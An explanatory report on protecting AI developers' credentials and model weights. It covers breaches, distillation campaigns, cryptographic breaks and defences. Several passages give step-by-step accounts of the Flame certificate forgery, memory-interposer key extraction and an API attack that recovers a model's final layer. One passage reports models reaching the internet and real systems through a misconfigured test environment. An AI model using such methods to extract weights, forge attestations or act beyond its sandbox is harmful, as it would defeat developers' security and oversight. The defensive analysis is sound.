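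This is probably the unauthorised use of Mythos that Bloomberg reported that month, since the model, date and contractor match. The two accounts differ on how the group got in. In Bloomberg's version, the group guessed the model's address and used access that one member already had. Anthropic's version adds a flaw and an API key, which would mean the group got in partly through a software flaw or a misconfiguration. Either way, revocation was fast but detection was slow, as it was in METR's case.

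### Twelve hours to Anthropic's Slack

The startup Cathedral reached Anthropic's Slack messages in October 2026, in the most public test of the company's defences. Anthropic runs a bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find and report security flaws. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's researchers spent several days trying to break in without success. They then used AI agents, which found a way in through third-party business software in less than 12 hours.

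The agents reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages. Inc. Russia, summarising the Washington Post's report, says employees had discussed advanced models in some of the messages. Anthropic said the testers had reached only a "limited set" of its sales, personnel and IT systems, and had not accessed source code, weights or customers' conversations with its models.

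These details change the classification of the incident. The breach apparently came through a software flaw in a supplier's product, though nobody has named the product. It could have happened even if Anthropic had handled its own keys perfectly. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software suppliers better, but said the whole industry struggles with the connections between suppliers' software and company systems.

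Anthropic disputes how much the test proved. It said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to a minimum. According to UA.News' *Стартап Cathedral менш ніж за 12 годин дістав доступ до даних Anthropic*, Anthropic also informed federal officials. It switched off the affected services until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws, and found no sign that anyone else had exploited them.

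Both sides can be right about the weights. The test shows a route to Slack, but an attacker would have needed further steps to get from there to a weight file. A list of who works on what would have made those steps easier, because a spy could use it to choose whom to deceive or bribe. The result is worse for know-how, because chat messages are one of the places where insights are found. A thief who reached Slack might already have had some of Anthropic's methods.

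### Who does the reviewing

A successful break-in proves that a route existed on the day of the test, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that none did, since the testers may have lacked time, skill or permission to try other routes. If Cathedral had stopped after the first few days, it would have found nothing, and Anthropic could have taken that as evidence of good security. A bug bounty also doesn't test most of what a state could do, such as bribing employees or tampering with equipment.

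RAND recommends harder tests as the stakes rise. At SL3, it recommends testing by an elite, well-funded outside team with access to the system's design and code, and at SL4, repeated attempts to steal the weights themselves. Results from such tests would be much stronger evidence about the safety of weights than the Slack case is. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published any, and they have a reasonable excuse, because a detailed account of what almost worked would help the next attacker.

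Developers usually decide what reviewers may examine, and they often pay for the work. The field is also small. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* notes that its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote RAND's 2024 study. His company, then called Pattern Labs, later worked with Anthropic on confidential computing. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the AI companies "could do a lot more and should frankly be required to". RAND thanks her, among other experts, for contributing to the study. Several of the available opinions therefore come from people who helped to shape RAND's scale, so they aren't fully independent confirmation of it, though they may still be right.

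Outsiders who review AI developers' security have their own interests. Cathedral sells cybersecurity services and had recently won contracts with three federal agencies when its findings became public. An alarming result was good for its business, although Anthropic confirmed the basic facts.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, may request an outside review of its risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) writes that the Trust had not done so for the August edition and recommends that it do so next time. He was also surprised by how much Anthropic had disclosed voluntarily. A developer that publishes its weaknesses will look worse than one that doesn't, so OpenAI's shorter record of public admissions about its weights is not evidence that it protects them better.

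### Can a developer reach SL5 and still do research at speed?

RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". None of the measures it recommended needed new science, but some of the necessary equipment didn't exist yet, and other measures could take years to put in place. RAND also thought developers would probably need help from national-security agencies.

Rosen thinks the obstacle is partly economic. World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高* reports her view that stronger protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling the supply chain more tightly and restricting employees' access, which would slow improvements to models. She wants the US government to share security expertise and classified threat assessments.

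How much restricting access to the weights would slow research depends on what researchers need to do with them. RAND argues that most uses don't require free access to the whole file. Researchers can test a model's behaviour using only its answers, and they can adjust the model by submitting jobs to a controlled system that doesn't release the weights. If such systems work well, a developer could reduce the number of people who can copy the weights without keeping others from their research. Some of RAND's experts wanted that number in the low tens, while others thought such a large cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

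Models that serve the public are harder to protect. RAND would keep weights on a completely separate network "except for production use", but a model in production has to answer millions of requests over the internet. For this, RAND proposed developing hardware, similar to the devices that guard master keys, that would run a model without ever releasing its weights. Until something like it exists, a developer might be able to protect an unreleased model at close to SL5, but not one that it sells.

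Isolation can also fail without anyone noticing. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic explained that a misconfigured test environment at another company had let Anthropic's models reach the internet and enter real systems. According to thezvi, the models had this unintended access in 141,006 test runs, and Anthropic found out only when it reviewed old records. The failure occurred in model testing rather than weight storage, but SL5 relies on the same kind of isolation.

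Protecting know-how would probably slow a company down more than protecting weights. Researchers can use weights through a controlled system, but compartmentalisation keeps colleagues from sharing ideas at all. A company that accepted this slowdown alone would also fall behind its competitors. Neuberger's proposal to make stronger security compulsory would remove that disadvantage against American developers but not foreign ones.

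## Attacks on the mathematics, the hardware and the model's outputs

The spying program Flame exploited a broken algorithm, which none of the thefts described so far is known to have done. Security researchers found Flame in May 2012 on roughly a thousand computers, mostly in the Middle East and especially in Iran. The Washington Post reported that the United States and Israel had developed it. Flame could spread through an office network by posing as a Microsoft update. Windows accepted the update because it seemed to carry Microsoft's signature, although nobody had stolen Microsoft's key.

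### How Flame forged a Microsoft certificate

Signing a long file directly would be slow, so the signer first computes a short fingerprint of it, called a hash, and signs that. If two files have the same hash, a signature on one is also valid for the other. Microsoft was still signing some certificates using MD5, which produces 128-bit hashes.

Finding two files with the same MD5 hash by trial and error takes about 2^64 attempts. By 2009 cryptographers had published a shortcut that needed about 2^39, even if the two files began with different text of the attacker's choice. At a trillion attempts a second, the shortcut cuts the time from seven months to half a second.

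The attack went roughly like this:

1. Microsoft ran a service that automatically issued certificates to companies for managing software licences. Windows trusted these certificates because they led back to Microsoft's own.
2. The attackers prepared two certificates with the same MD5 hash. One was an ordinary licence certificate. The other could sign software for any version of Windows.
3. They requested the ordinary one. For the hashes to match, they had to predict the serial number and time that Microsoft's server would write into it, so they probably needed many tries.
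4. They copied Microsoft's signature from the ordinary certificate to the other one.
5. An infected computer told its neighbours that it was the Windows update server and sent them Flame, signed with the forged certificate.

On older versions of Windows, the ordinary licence certificate could already sign software, which was an access-control failure. The attackers needed the mathematical attack only for newer versions, where Microsoft could not have stopped them by improving how it stored or replaced its keys.

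Microsoft could have stopped the attackers by dropping MD5. Researchers had publicly forged a certificate this way in 2008, so the Flame case also resembles those in the MIT study where products kept using ciphers after cryptographers had broken them. Marc Stevens, a Dutch cryptographer who had helped develop the public method, found that Flame used an unpublished variant. A state evidently had its own experts working on the problem, and their attack went unnoticed for about two years.

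Breaks of established algorithms are rare. Cloudflare's *No, AI did not break post-quantum cryptography* (2023) names RC4, from 1987, as the last cipher to fail catastrophically and SHA-1, from 1995, as the last hash method to suffer a big break. But according to the cr.yp.to cryptography blog (2026), security compromises often come from mathematical attacks and often from software problems. The two sources differ partly because the cr.yp.to post is about new methods designed to resist quantum computers, and new methods do fail. In 2022 researchers broke two candidates, Rainbow and SIKE, that had survived years of review in a competition run by NIST. Each attack took an ordinary computer a few days at most, but hardly anyone depended on either method yet.

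### What OpenAI and Anthropic found

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies left out most of what an outsider would need to judge the danger.

| Subject | Disclosed | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms affected | Some in use on the internet, but not NIST's post-quantum standards | Their names |
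| Cause | A weakness in the mathematics, which has always been there | What the weakness is |
| Discovery | Made in recent months while testing unreleased models | The methods and exact dates |
| Danger | No immediate threat to the public | The cost of an attack, and whether it works on keys of the size in use |

A programmer can't patch a weakness in an algorithm's mathematics, because every correct implementation has it. Users have to switch to a different algorithm.

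The companies didn't say whether they had found the same weakness. If they had, other developers with similar models could probably find it too. The companies warned that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing this research. According to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*, they have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping attackers. The findings are now worth stealing, and a description of a mathematical shortcut could be far smaller than a weight file.

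The US National Security Agency (NSA) had given its own warning three days earlier. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* quotes the agency as saying that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some systems in use, and that these, together with concerns about quantum computers, presented a "significant threat". On the same day, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the cybersecurity agency CISA said in a calmer joint statement that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography in use (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

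Both assessments can be true, because the agencies ruled out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. An attack might be possible today but too expensive for anyone except a few states, or it might become cheap in a few years. For a common type of key based on a 256-bit elliptic curve, the best published attack with ordinary computers needs about 2^128 steps. If a new shortcut reduced that to 2^80, one machine doing a trillion steps a second would need about 38,000 years, but 100,000 such machines would need less than five months. A state might pay for that to get one very valuable key, while a criminal gang would find an easier target. If the shortcut reduced the work to 2^60 steps, a single machine would finish in 13 days and the threat would be widespread. Nobody outside a small group knows where the real discoveries fall on this scale.

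OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. They had expected to finish several years from now. The change suggests that they take the danger seriously. Because it is expensive, it is better evidence of what they privately believe than a carefully negotiated press statement.

### Is P-256 the weak algorithm?

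Google announced on 3 December that its Chrome browser would stop trusting certain certificates from 15 March 2027, which gave website operators just over 100 days. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* describes the change, which applies to certificate authorities (the organisations that sign websites' certificates) that use ECDSA P-256 keys. Microsoft announced the same change for its Edge browser. Exame's *OpenAI e Anthropic confirmam descoberta de falhas na criptografia da internet* (2026) notes that neither company's announcement named P-256 as the target of the secret findings.

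Still, quantum computers alone don't easily explain Google's preference for replacement certificates that comply with CNSA 1.0, an older US government list of approved algorithms. That list includes RSA and a larger elliptic curve, P-384, and a sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break both. Moving from P-256 to either makes much more sense if Google is worried about an attack on P-256 with ordinary computers.

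Infobae's *Chrome mostrará advertencia en páginas web con ciertos certificados de seguridad* (2026) reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, understands there has been a substantial advance of this "classical" kind. Mozilla hasn't seen the findings. UA.News' *Chrome припинить довіру до частини HTTPS-сертифікатів 15 березня* adds that Schneier heard of a possible break of P-256 from a source he considers reliable, but its nature and scale are unclear. P-256 is therefore the most likely candidate, but the evidence is one company's precautions, one organisation's second-hand understanding and one anonymous source.

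If it is P-256, AI services are among those exposed. According to Infobae, the news site BleepingComputer found P-256 keys in the certificate chains of OpenAI, ChatGPT, Grok and Anthropic's API. In a separate count, issuers with P-256 keys had signed 173.2 million of the 629.3 million new certificates in November, or 27.5 percent.

### What a break in public-key cryptography would expose

When a program connects to an AI provider's server, the two sides have to agree on a secret key even though someone may be listening. An older relative of the elliptic-curve method shows how they do it. Both sides use the public numbers 5 and 47, and keep only remainders after dividing by 47:

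- The program picks a secret number, 9, and sends the remainder of 5^9, which is 40.
- The server picks 13 and sends the remainder of 5^13, which is 43.
- The program computes the remainder of 43^9, and the server that of 40^13. Both get 22, which becomes their shared key.

An eavesdropper sees 5, 47, 40 and 43. To get the shared key, 22, they can look for the power of 5 that leaves a remainder of 40 when divided by 47. With numbers this small they need to try at most 46 powers, but with real ones the search is hopeless unless someone finds a shortcut.

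Key exchange is only one use of public-key cryptography. Help Net Security's *Chrome’s March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* (2026) distinguishes it from the signatures on certificates, which let a browser check that it has reached the right server. Other systems rely on signatures too. If someone could break the methods that a given system uses, the consequences would be these:

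| What the method protects | What an attacker could do | What else the attacker would need |
|---|---|---|
| Key exchange for a connection | Read the traffic, including API keys | A recording of the traffic |
| A server's certificate | Pose as the AI provider and collect customers' API keys | A way to redirect customers' connections |
| Signed login tokens | Log in as any user | A service that accepts tokens signed this way |
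| Software signatures | Pass off malicious code as an official update | A way to deliver the update |
| Hardware attestation | Make an unprotected machine look like a protected one | Contact with the service that releases the model's key |

The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) describes the same two dangers from a powerful quantum computer, which could decrypt data and defeat authentication. A mathematical shortcut that let ordinary computers do this would bring the dangers sooner.

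Recorded traffic is the only case in which an attacker can start work before the encryption can be broken. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* describes this strategy, known as "harvest now, decrypt later", and quotes the NSA as saying that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data. An API key recovered years later is useless if its owner has replaced it, but GitGuardian's retest of old secrets suggests that many recorded keys would still work. Weights never stop working, although they lose value as better models appear. To steal them this way, an attacker would have to record almost the whole transfer of a very large file.

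*Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) reports that more than 35 percent of the non-automated web traffic measured at Cloudflare already used post-quantum encryption. Programs generate most API traffic, so that figure doesn't show how many API keys are protected this way.

An attacker doesn't need a recording to forge signed tokens or software signatures. Microsoft publishes the public halves of its token-signing keys so that programs can check tokens. Anyone who could calculate a private key from its public half could forge tokens as Storm-0558 did, but without stealing a key. Tokens signed with a single shared secret, such as those in the AI services described earlier, have no public half and would be safe from this attack. A break in software signatures would allow another attack like Flame. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NSA warns that the algorithms in firmware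 signatures and hardware roots of trust are especially difficult to update. Firmware is the built-in software that starts a device, and a root of trust is the part of the hardware that checks it. Owners may therefore have to buy new machines.

A thief with a shortcut against elliptic curves still couldn't read a weight file encrypted with a symmetric cipher such as AES. These ciphers use one random key, and there is no published value from which anyone could calculate it. The best AI-discovered attack on AES made public so far is one Anthropic reported in July 2026. It improved on earlier attacks against a version with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the usual ten, but it needed 2^105 chosen messages and didn't threaten the full cipher.

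The thief might still get the file's data key another way. Anyone who had recorded the key service sending it to a server could recover it by breaking that connection's key exchange. Some developers may also encrypt the data key with a public-key method, and breaking that method would be enough. Or the thief could forge an attestation and request the key. Intel's processors sign their attestations with P-256 keys, while AMD's use the larger P-384 curve.

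### Anthropic's lattice result

Five days before the joint statement, on 30 November, Anthropic published four papers about the mathematics of the replacement algorithms. The companies say the two sets of findings are unrelated. Early coverage mixed them up, and Otto linked the NSA's warning to the lattice papers because the companies hadn't yet announced the other findings.

NIST's main post-quantum standards are ML-KEM, which sets up shared keys, and ML-DSA, which makes signatures. Both are based on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. The underlying problem can be stated as a set of equations with small errors. Suppose someone publishes "3*x* + 5*y* is about 22" and "7*x* + 2*y* is about 19". The secret values are 2 and 3, which give exactly 21 and 20. With two unknowns, school algebra and some rounding are enough to find them. With hundreds of unknowns, and numbers that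 wrap around at a fixed limit, the small errors make the secret values impractical to find by any known method.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA publish equations with hundreds of unknowns. To save space, they generate these equations from a regular pattern, which cryptographers call a structured lattice. Anthropic's main paper describes a way for a quantum computer to exploit this kind of structure. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that the running time is quasi-polynomial if the problem grows in a certain way, which means the work grows much more slowly than it does for an exponential method.

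That kind of speed-up can be useless in practice. Suppose the old attack takes 2^*n* steps for a problem of size *n*, and the new one takes 2 raised to the cube of log₂ *n*. At size 256, the new attack is far slower, taking 2^512 steps instead of 2^256. It is faster at large sizes, such as 4,096, where it takes 2^1728 steps instead of 2^4096. But nobody uses keys that big, and both attacks would still take far too many steps to carry out.

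The real result has the same limitation. A panel of 21 independent cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that 2^1000 quantum operations wouldn't be enough to break even the smallest versions of the two standards. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) gives the minimum number of operations as a 302-digit number, which is consistent with the panel's figure. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) says the computer would need 2^1000 quantum bits, rather than operations, but neither is feasible. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* adds that older attacks on the standards need far less computing power and are still impractical.

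The attack doesn't threaten today's systems, so one cryptocurrency executive had reason to dismiss it in the words The Block used as a headline, *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). It still surprised cryptographers, who hadn't expected the structure to help an attacker this much. Anthropic said it had become less confident in structured lattices over the long run and more confident in unstructured ones, which are slower to use. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, the review group expects others to improve the attack soon and doesn't know whether improvements could ever threaten the real standards. NIST evaluated the published papers and kept its confidence in both.

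The secret findings make the lattice result more important. Google recommends a hybrid key exchange that combines an elliptic curve called X25519 with ML-KEM, so an attacker has to break both. If the secret findings also affected that curve, only ML-KEM would still protect the exchange.

People trust a cryptographic algorithm because decades of attempts to break it have failed, and AI models can now make many more attempts. In 2026 these models produced the attack on reduced AES, another on the proposed signature method HAWK, the lattice result and the findings that remain secret. None has led to a known theft, but the small number of past breaks is weaker evidence that future breaks will be rare than it was a year ago.

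### Physical attacks on confidential computing

In October 2025, academic teams published three attacks on confidential computing, named Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket. The parts cost about $50 for Battering RAM and less than $1,000 for the others. Between them, the attacks worked on confidential computing systems from Intel and AMD.

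The processor encrypts data before sending it to memory, so someone watching the connection sees only scrambled values. To save time and space, however, the affected processors encrypt the same value in the same place the same way every time. WireTap and TEE.fail took advantage of this:

1. The attacker makes the processor handle known values and records what each looks like when encrypted.
2. They then have it sign an attestation with its private key, and watch the memory traffic.
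3. They recognise some of the encrypted values from their list, and so learn the secret numbers used in the calculation.
4. From those numbers and the finished signature, they work out the private key.

Battering RAM's board instead sends the processor to the wrong memory address at chosen moments, so the processor reads old data or lets the attacker's software reach protected data. None of the three attacks breaks the cipher.

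The attackers needed to open a server and install the board, and to control the server's operating system so that they could direct the processor. A data-centre technician, a cloud provider or a government with power over the building could do this, but a criminal with a stolen password couldn't do it from another country.

An attacker can buy a genuine server, extract its attestation key at home, and use that key to make any machine look protected, so they don't need to attack the machine that runs the model. If the developer's key-release service accepts every genuine processor, it will send the model's key to the attacker. To prevent this, the service would have to check that the request came from a particular machine in a known building. TEE.fail also showed that forged processor attestations could undermine NVIDIA's protection for AI chips, because the system's attestation relies on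 both kinds of chip.

Intel and AMD responded that their products don't promise to stop physical attacks of this kind, and NVIDIA's threat model similarly excludes them. That describes the products fairly, but a developer that rents machines abroad may need this protection. RAND includes confidential computing among its defences against state agencies, the attackers most able to get into a data centre.

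Some attacks need no physical access. In January 2026 German researchers published StackWarp, which let someone who controlled the host machine interfere with protected programs on AMD processors. AMD could fix StackWarp with an update, but the weakness behind the interposer attacks is harder to remove because it follows from how the memory encryption works. There is no publicly known theft of weights by any of these methods.

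### Recovering part of a model from its answers

Every answer a model gives reveals a little about its weights. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) shows how much an attacker can learn with only ordinary access to OpenAI's API.

To choose the next token, a language model first reduces the text so far to a list of numbers, *h*, perhaps a few thousand long. Its last layer multiplies *h* by a table of weights, *W*. The result, *W* × *h*, is a list of scores, one for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in the model's vocabulary.

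A tiny model might have a hidden list of two numbers and a vocabulary of four tokens. Its scores might be 3, 1, 4 and 5 for one question and 1, 2, 3 and 0 for another. In both cases, the third score is the sum of the first two, and the fourth is twice the first minus the second. These relations come from *W* and hold for every question. An outsider who collects enough scores can discover them, learn that the hidden list has two numbers, and reconstruct *W* except for an unknown mixing of its columns.

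OpenAI's API gave the probabilities of only the few most likely tokens, but it let customers raise or lower the score of any token. By raising the scores of different tokens in turn, the team could work out the remaining scores. It recovered the last layers of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20 each, and found that their hidden lists had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. The team estimated that recovering the last layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the team warned them.

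A thief with only the last layer doesn't have a working model. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, and its last layer turns a list of 15,000 numbers into scores for 200,000 tokens. That layer would have three billion weights, or 0.3 percent of the total. The method can't extract the deeper layers, because their calculations aren't simple multiplications that an outsider can undo from the scores.

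### Distillation copies behaviour

A competitor can instead train its own model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation. This requires many good questions and a way to keep asking them. On 8 September 2026 the NSA (2026), the FBI and CISA issued an advisory accusing AI companies in China of distillation on an "industrial scale". eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the advisory concerned six companies, whose targets included Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

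In February, Anthropic had described how such a campaign works. It said three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary customer could easily reach. Anthropic isn't a neutral source, because it competes with these developers and supports restrictions on selling them chips, but only Anthropic can see the accounts.

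An attacker can distill a model without breaking a cipher or stealing a key, because anyone who opens an account under a false name gets a valid API key. This is closest to an access control failure, since the provider admits a customer it meant to refuse. Stolen keys would also work, and their owner would pay for the usage.

A model trained on another model's answers has its own weights and may have a different design. It resembles the original most closely on the kinds of questions its maker asked, and it may lack abilities that nobody thought to test. Its maker also has to pay for training, though less than it would cost to develop the same abilities independently. A thief who steals the weights gets all of the original's abilities at once and can study or alter the model in private. Closing the accounts used for copying stops further collection, but the developer can't take back the answers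 already collected, just as it can't take back stolen weights.

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is especially useful for distillation because it shows how to reach an answer. OpenAI hides the full text from customers. Its API can give them an encrypted copy, which they send back with their next question for OpenAI's server to decrypt.

In October 2026, researchers at the security company Xint reported a flaw in this arrangement. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the flaw was in compaction, the process that shortens a long conversation so that it fits in the model's memory. The flaw let the researchers move reasoning from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper. For example, a second model that is less reliable at keeping the reasoning secret might repeat it in its answer.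 Whoever collected that text would have better training material but would not have OpenAI's weights.

OpenAI's server did the decrypting, so the researchers didn't need to break the encryption or steal OpenAI's key. The London bank in Anderson's study made a similar mistake when it encrypted customers' PINs without tying each one to an account number.

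## What the evidence implies for protecting credentials and weights

A company can't stop every employee from pasting a key into the wrong file, but it can make the key nearly useless by the time someone finds it. Most useful measures for protecting credentials work this way. Weights need other measures too, because a stolen copy never expires.

### Short-lived tokens in place of stored keys

A program running in the cloud usually has an identity already, because the cloud provider knows which customer's machine it is running on and can sign a short statement to confirm it. Through workload identity federation, Anthropic and OpenAI now accept these statements instead of an API key. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* announces that this works for every part of the Claude API.

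According to Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, the exchange goes like this:

1. An administrator tells Anthropic which identity provider to trust, for instance AWS or GitHub. The administrator also writes a rule, such as "our production server may act as this service account". A service account is an identity for a program instead of a person.
2. The identity provider gives the running program a signed statement of what it is. The statement expires soon.
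3. The program sends the statement to Anthropic.
4. Anthropic checks the signature with the identity provider's public key and compares the details with the rule.
5. If they match, Anthropic returns an access token, which the program sends with each request.
6. Two minutes before the token expires, the program starts the exchange again.

The token lasts an hour by default, and the customer can choose anything from a minute to a day. It also can't last more than twice the time left on the statement, so a statement with ten minutes left gives a token that lasts at most 20 minutes. Anthropic normally accepts each statement only once, which stops a thief from exchanging a used one.

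The customer never stores an Anthropic key, so they cannot publish one by accident. A token of this kind would expire within a day, whereas most of the secrets that GitGuardian confirmed as working in 2022 still worked four years later.

Thieves can do a lot in an hour, though. The supplier to Jet Night ran up nearly $1 million in under eight hours, or about $125,000 an hour. Outsiders tried decoy keys posted on GitHub within two to six minutes. A token that lasts ten minutes, as Anthropic's setup page suggests, would leave thieves little time to use it, unlike one that lasts a day.

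A rule that issued tokens only to METR's own machines would have refused the researcher's personal server, and the agent would have had no METR credential to give away. If the researcher had persuaded someone to add the server to the rule, short-lived tokens would have helped much less, because the attacker had arranged lasting access to the server and could have kept requesting new ones. LiteLLM's build system had the same weakness, because the tampered scanner ran inside it. Expiry limits what a thief can do with a token copied elsewhere, but it does little against an intruder who stays on the machine.

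One option in OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* deals with copied tokens more directly by requiring the program to present a certificate along with the token, so a thief who has only the token can't use it. However, the customer must once again guard a private key, in this case the certificate's.

Anthropic warns that the method is only as secure as the identity provider that signs the statements. The method can also fail if a rule is too broad. For example, if the rule accepts any project in a company's GitHub account, an intruder in the least important project can get a token.

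The main difficulty is that every program has to be moved, and some are easily missed. If an old API key is still in a program's settings, Anthropic's software uses it and ignores the new arrangement, so the customer may wrongly believe it has stopped using stored keys. OpenAI's coding tool Codex has the opposite order of precedence. As a compromise, customers on Amazon's cloud who aren't ready for the full exchange can use temporary Claude keys, which last 12 hours by default according to AWS's documentation.

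### Narrow permissions

A short-lived token can still have broad permissions. By default, Anthropic's tokens can do everything an ordinary API key for the same workspace can, so the customer has to restrict them separately. OpenAI lets an administrator limit each program to certain API functions. Those limits can only reduce the service account's permissions.

Narrower permissions would have kept old Google Maps keys from giving access to Gemini, and Microsoft's download link from exposing the passwords in its backups. But Sysdig's case shows that even a few permissions can give too much access, so someone has to check what each one lets its holder obtain.

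The best evidence that narrow permissions work comes from the theft at METR, where the thief got no access to unreleased models. METR has since reduced permissions further and moved its public applications to an environment separate from its internal systems, so that a mistake in a public application can't expose internal data.

Narrow permissions take staff time to set up. Someone must work out what every program needs, and a program stops working if they leave something out. That probably explains why so many keys grant access to everything.

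### Blocking and revoking leaked keys

A secret scanner can run before code becomes public as well as afterwards. When a developer uploads changes, the code-sharing site checks them for known key formats and blocks the upload if it finds a match. This delays the developer by a few minutes but keeps the key from becoming public.

This works poorly for passwords and for providers the site hasn't yet added. Website developers should also scan the bundled files their build tools produce. Counts of leaked keys include only the keys that got through, so nobody can tell from them how many leaks such checks prevented.

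When a key leaks, the provider can revoke it without waiting for the owner, because it can check a suspicious string against its own list of keys. The evidence for automatic revocation is better than for most measures here. When GitGuardian and Google reported leaked certificate keys, the issuers revoked every affected certificate, while most of the owners didn't reply. Most of the website keys that Demir and colleagues reported to their owners kept working.

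Providers can still respond too slowly. AWS took hours to restrict Codatus's decoy keys, but outsiders tried one within minutes. Revocation can also interrupt a customer's service without warning, so a provider may prefer to block the most dangerous actions first. Revoking publicly exposed keys would not have helped METR, whose key never appeared in public.

### Spending limits

With a spending limit, the provider refuses further requests once their total cost reaches a set amount. The thief in the METR case used about $600,000 worth of credits in three weeks, or about $28,600 a day if spread evenly. A cap of $2,000 a day would have held the loss to $42,000, or 7 percent of the total. If reaching the cap had also prompted someone to revoke the key that day, the loss would have been about $2,000.

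METR couldn't set a spending cap on that kind of key at the time. It has since added spending alerts where it can and worked to reduce false alarms. An alert is weaker than a cap because someone has to read it and act on it.

A spending cap is useful only if it is below what a thief would spend and above what the owner needs. METR runs large tests, so a limit of $2,000 a day on its whole account might stop its work. It could instead give each project its own key and cap, with a low cap for a researcher's experiments. However, a thief who stole ten keys capped at $2,000 a day each could spend $20,000 a day.

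Customers with small, steady bills have an easier choice. The Mexican company whose case Tech Newsday reported normally spent about $6 a day. A daily cap of $60, ten times that amount, would have limited its two-day loss to $120 instead of $82,314.

The provider also has to keep its totals nearly up to date, because an hourly check could have missed the entire two-minute attack that CrowdStrike reported. A cap does not protect data, since reading a confidential file may cost a fraction of a cent. A thief who reaches the cap also stops the owner from working until the next day.

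### Fewer people and fewer copies

A developer cannot cap the daily harm from stolen weights, so it has to prevent them from being copied. In most incidents at AI developers where the means of access is known, the person responsible already had legitimate access to the files or the building, so developers have good reason to reduce the number of people who can read the weights.

At SL3, RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to copy weights. Up to 50 could work with them freely on an isolated network, and up to 100 could run their own programs on them through a machine with limited output. Everyone else would use an interface that never returns the weights. For example, a researcher adjusting a model could send in text, receive the results and send back corrections.

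Such interfaces are hard to design because even a function that returns a single weight could leak the whole model if a program called it a trillion times. RAND also notes that much existing research software doesn't fit these rules, including popular tools for finding bugs and for studying a model's internals. People who use these tools would have to work in the isolated room or wait for new ones.

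### What a second approver adds

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's two-person rule for access to model weights. An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at that moment. Access ends automatically after a limited time. One stolen account or one dishonest employee is therefore not enough to get the weights this way.

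How much protection a second person's approval adds depends on how many people may give it. Suppose an attacker has a 5 percent chance of taking over any particular employee's account, independent of the others. If one named colleague has to approve, the attacker has a 0.25 percent chance of taking over both accounts. But if any of 50 colleagues may approve, the chance of taking over at least one of their accounts is about 92 percent, so the attacker's overall chance falls only from 5 percent to 4.6 percent. A short list of approvers is safer, but it means longer waits when they are busy or asleep.

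The second person also has to understand what they are approving. At the bank in Anderson's study, auditors and senior managers took part in the key ceremony while a borrowed laptop recorded the key. It must also be impossible to bypass the rule. Anthropic said in 2025 that it was still reducing the exceptions to its controls. At SL4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours before any change to the code that protects the weights, so that someone with several stolen accounts can't propose and approve a change overnight.

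Anthropic doesn't claim that its standard stops state attackers who target the company specifically, or "sophisticated" insiders, whom it defines as people who already have access to systems that process weights or can request it. Those are the insiders most likely to succeed in stealing weights. The two-person rule should make theft harder for them too, but Anthropic hasn't published a test of how much harder.

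### Hardware that guards the keys and the memory

A hardware security module keeps an intruder from copying a key, but not from using it through an approved server. If Microsoft's old signing key had existed only inside such a module, Storm-0558 would have needed continued access to the module, which Microsoft could have cut off. This benefit is likely but not certain, because nobody knows how the group got the key.

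One drawback is the risk of losing the key. At SL5, RAND would allow no way to recover the key except through the module, so if the module failed, the copy of the weights protected by that key would be useless. A developer could tolerate that loss if it had another copy under a different key.

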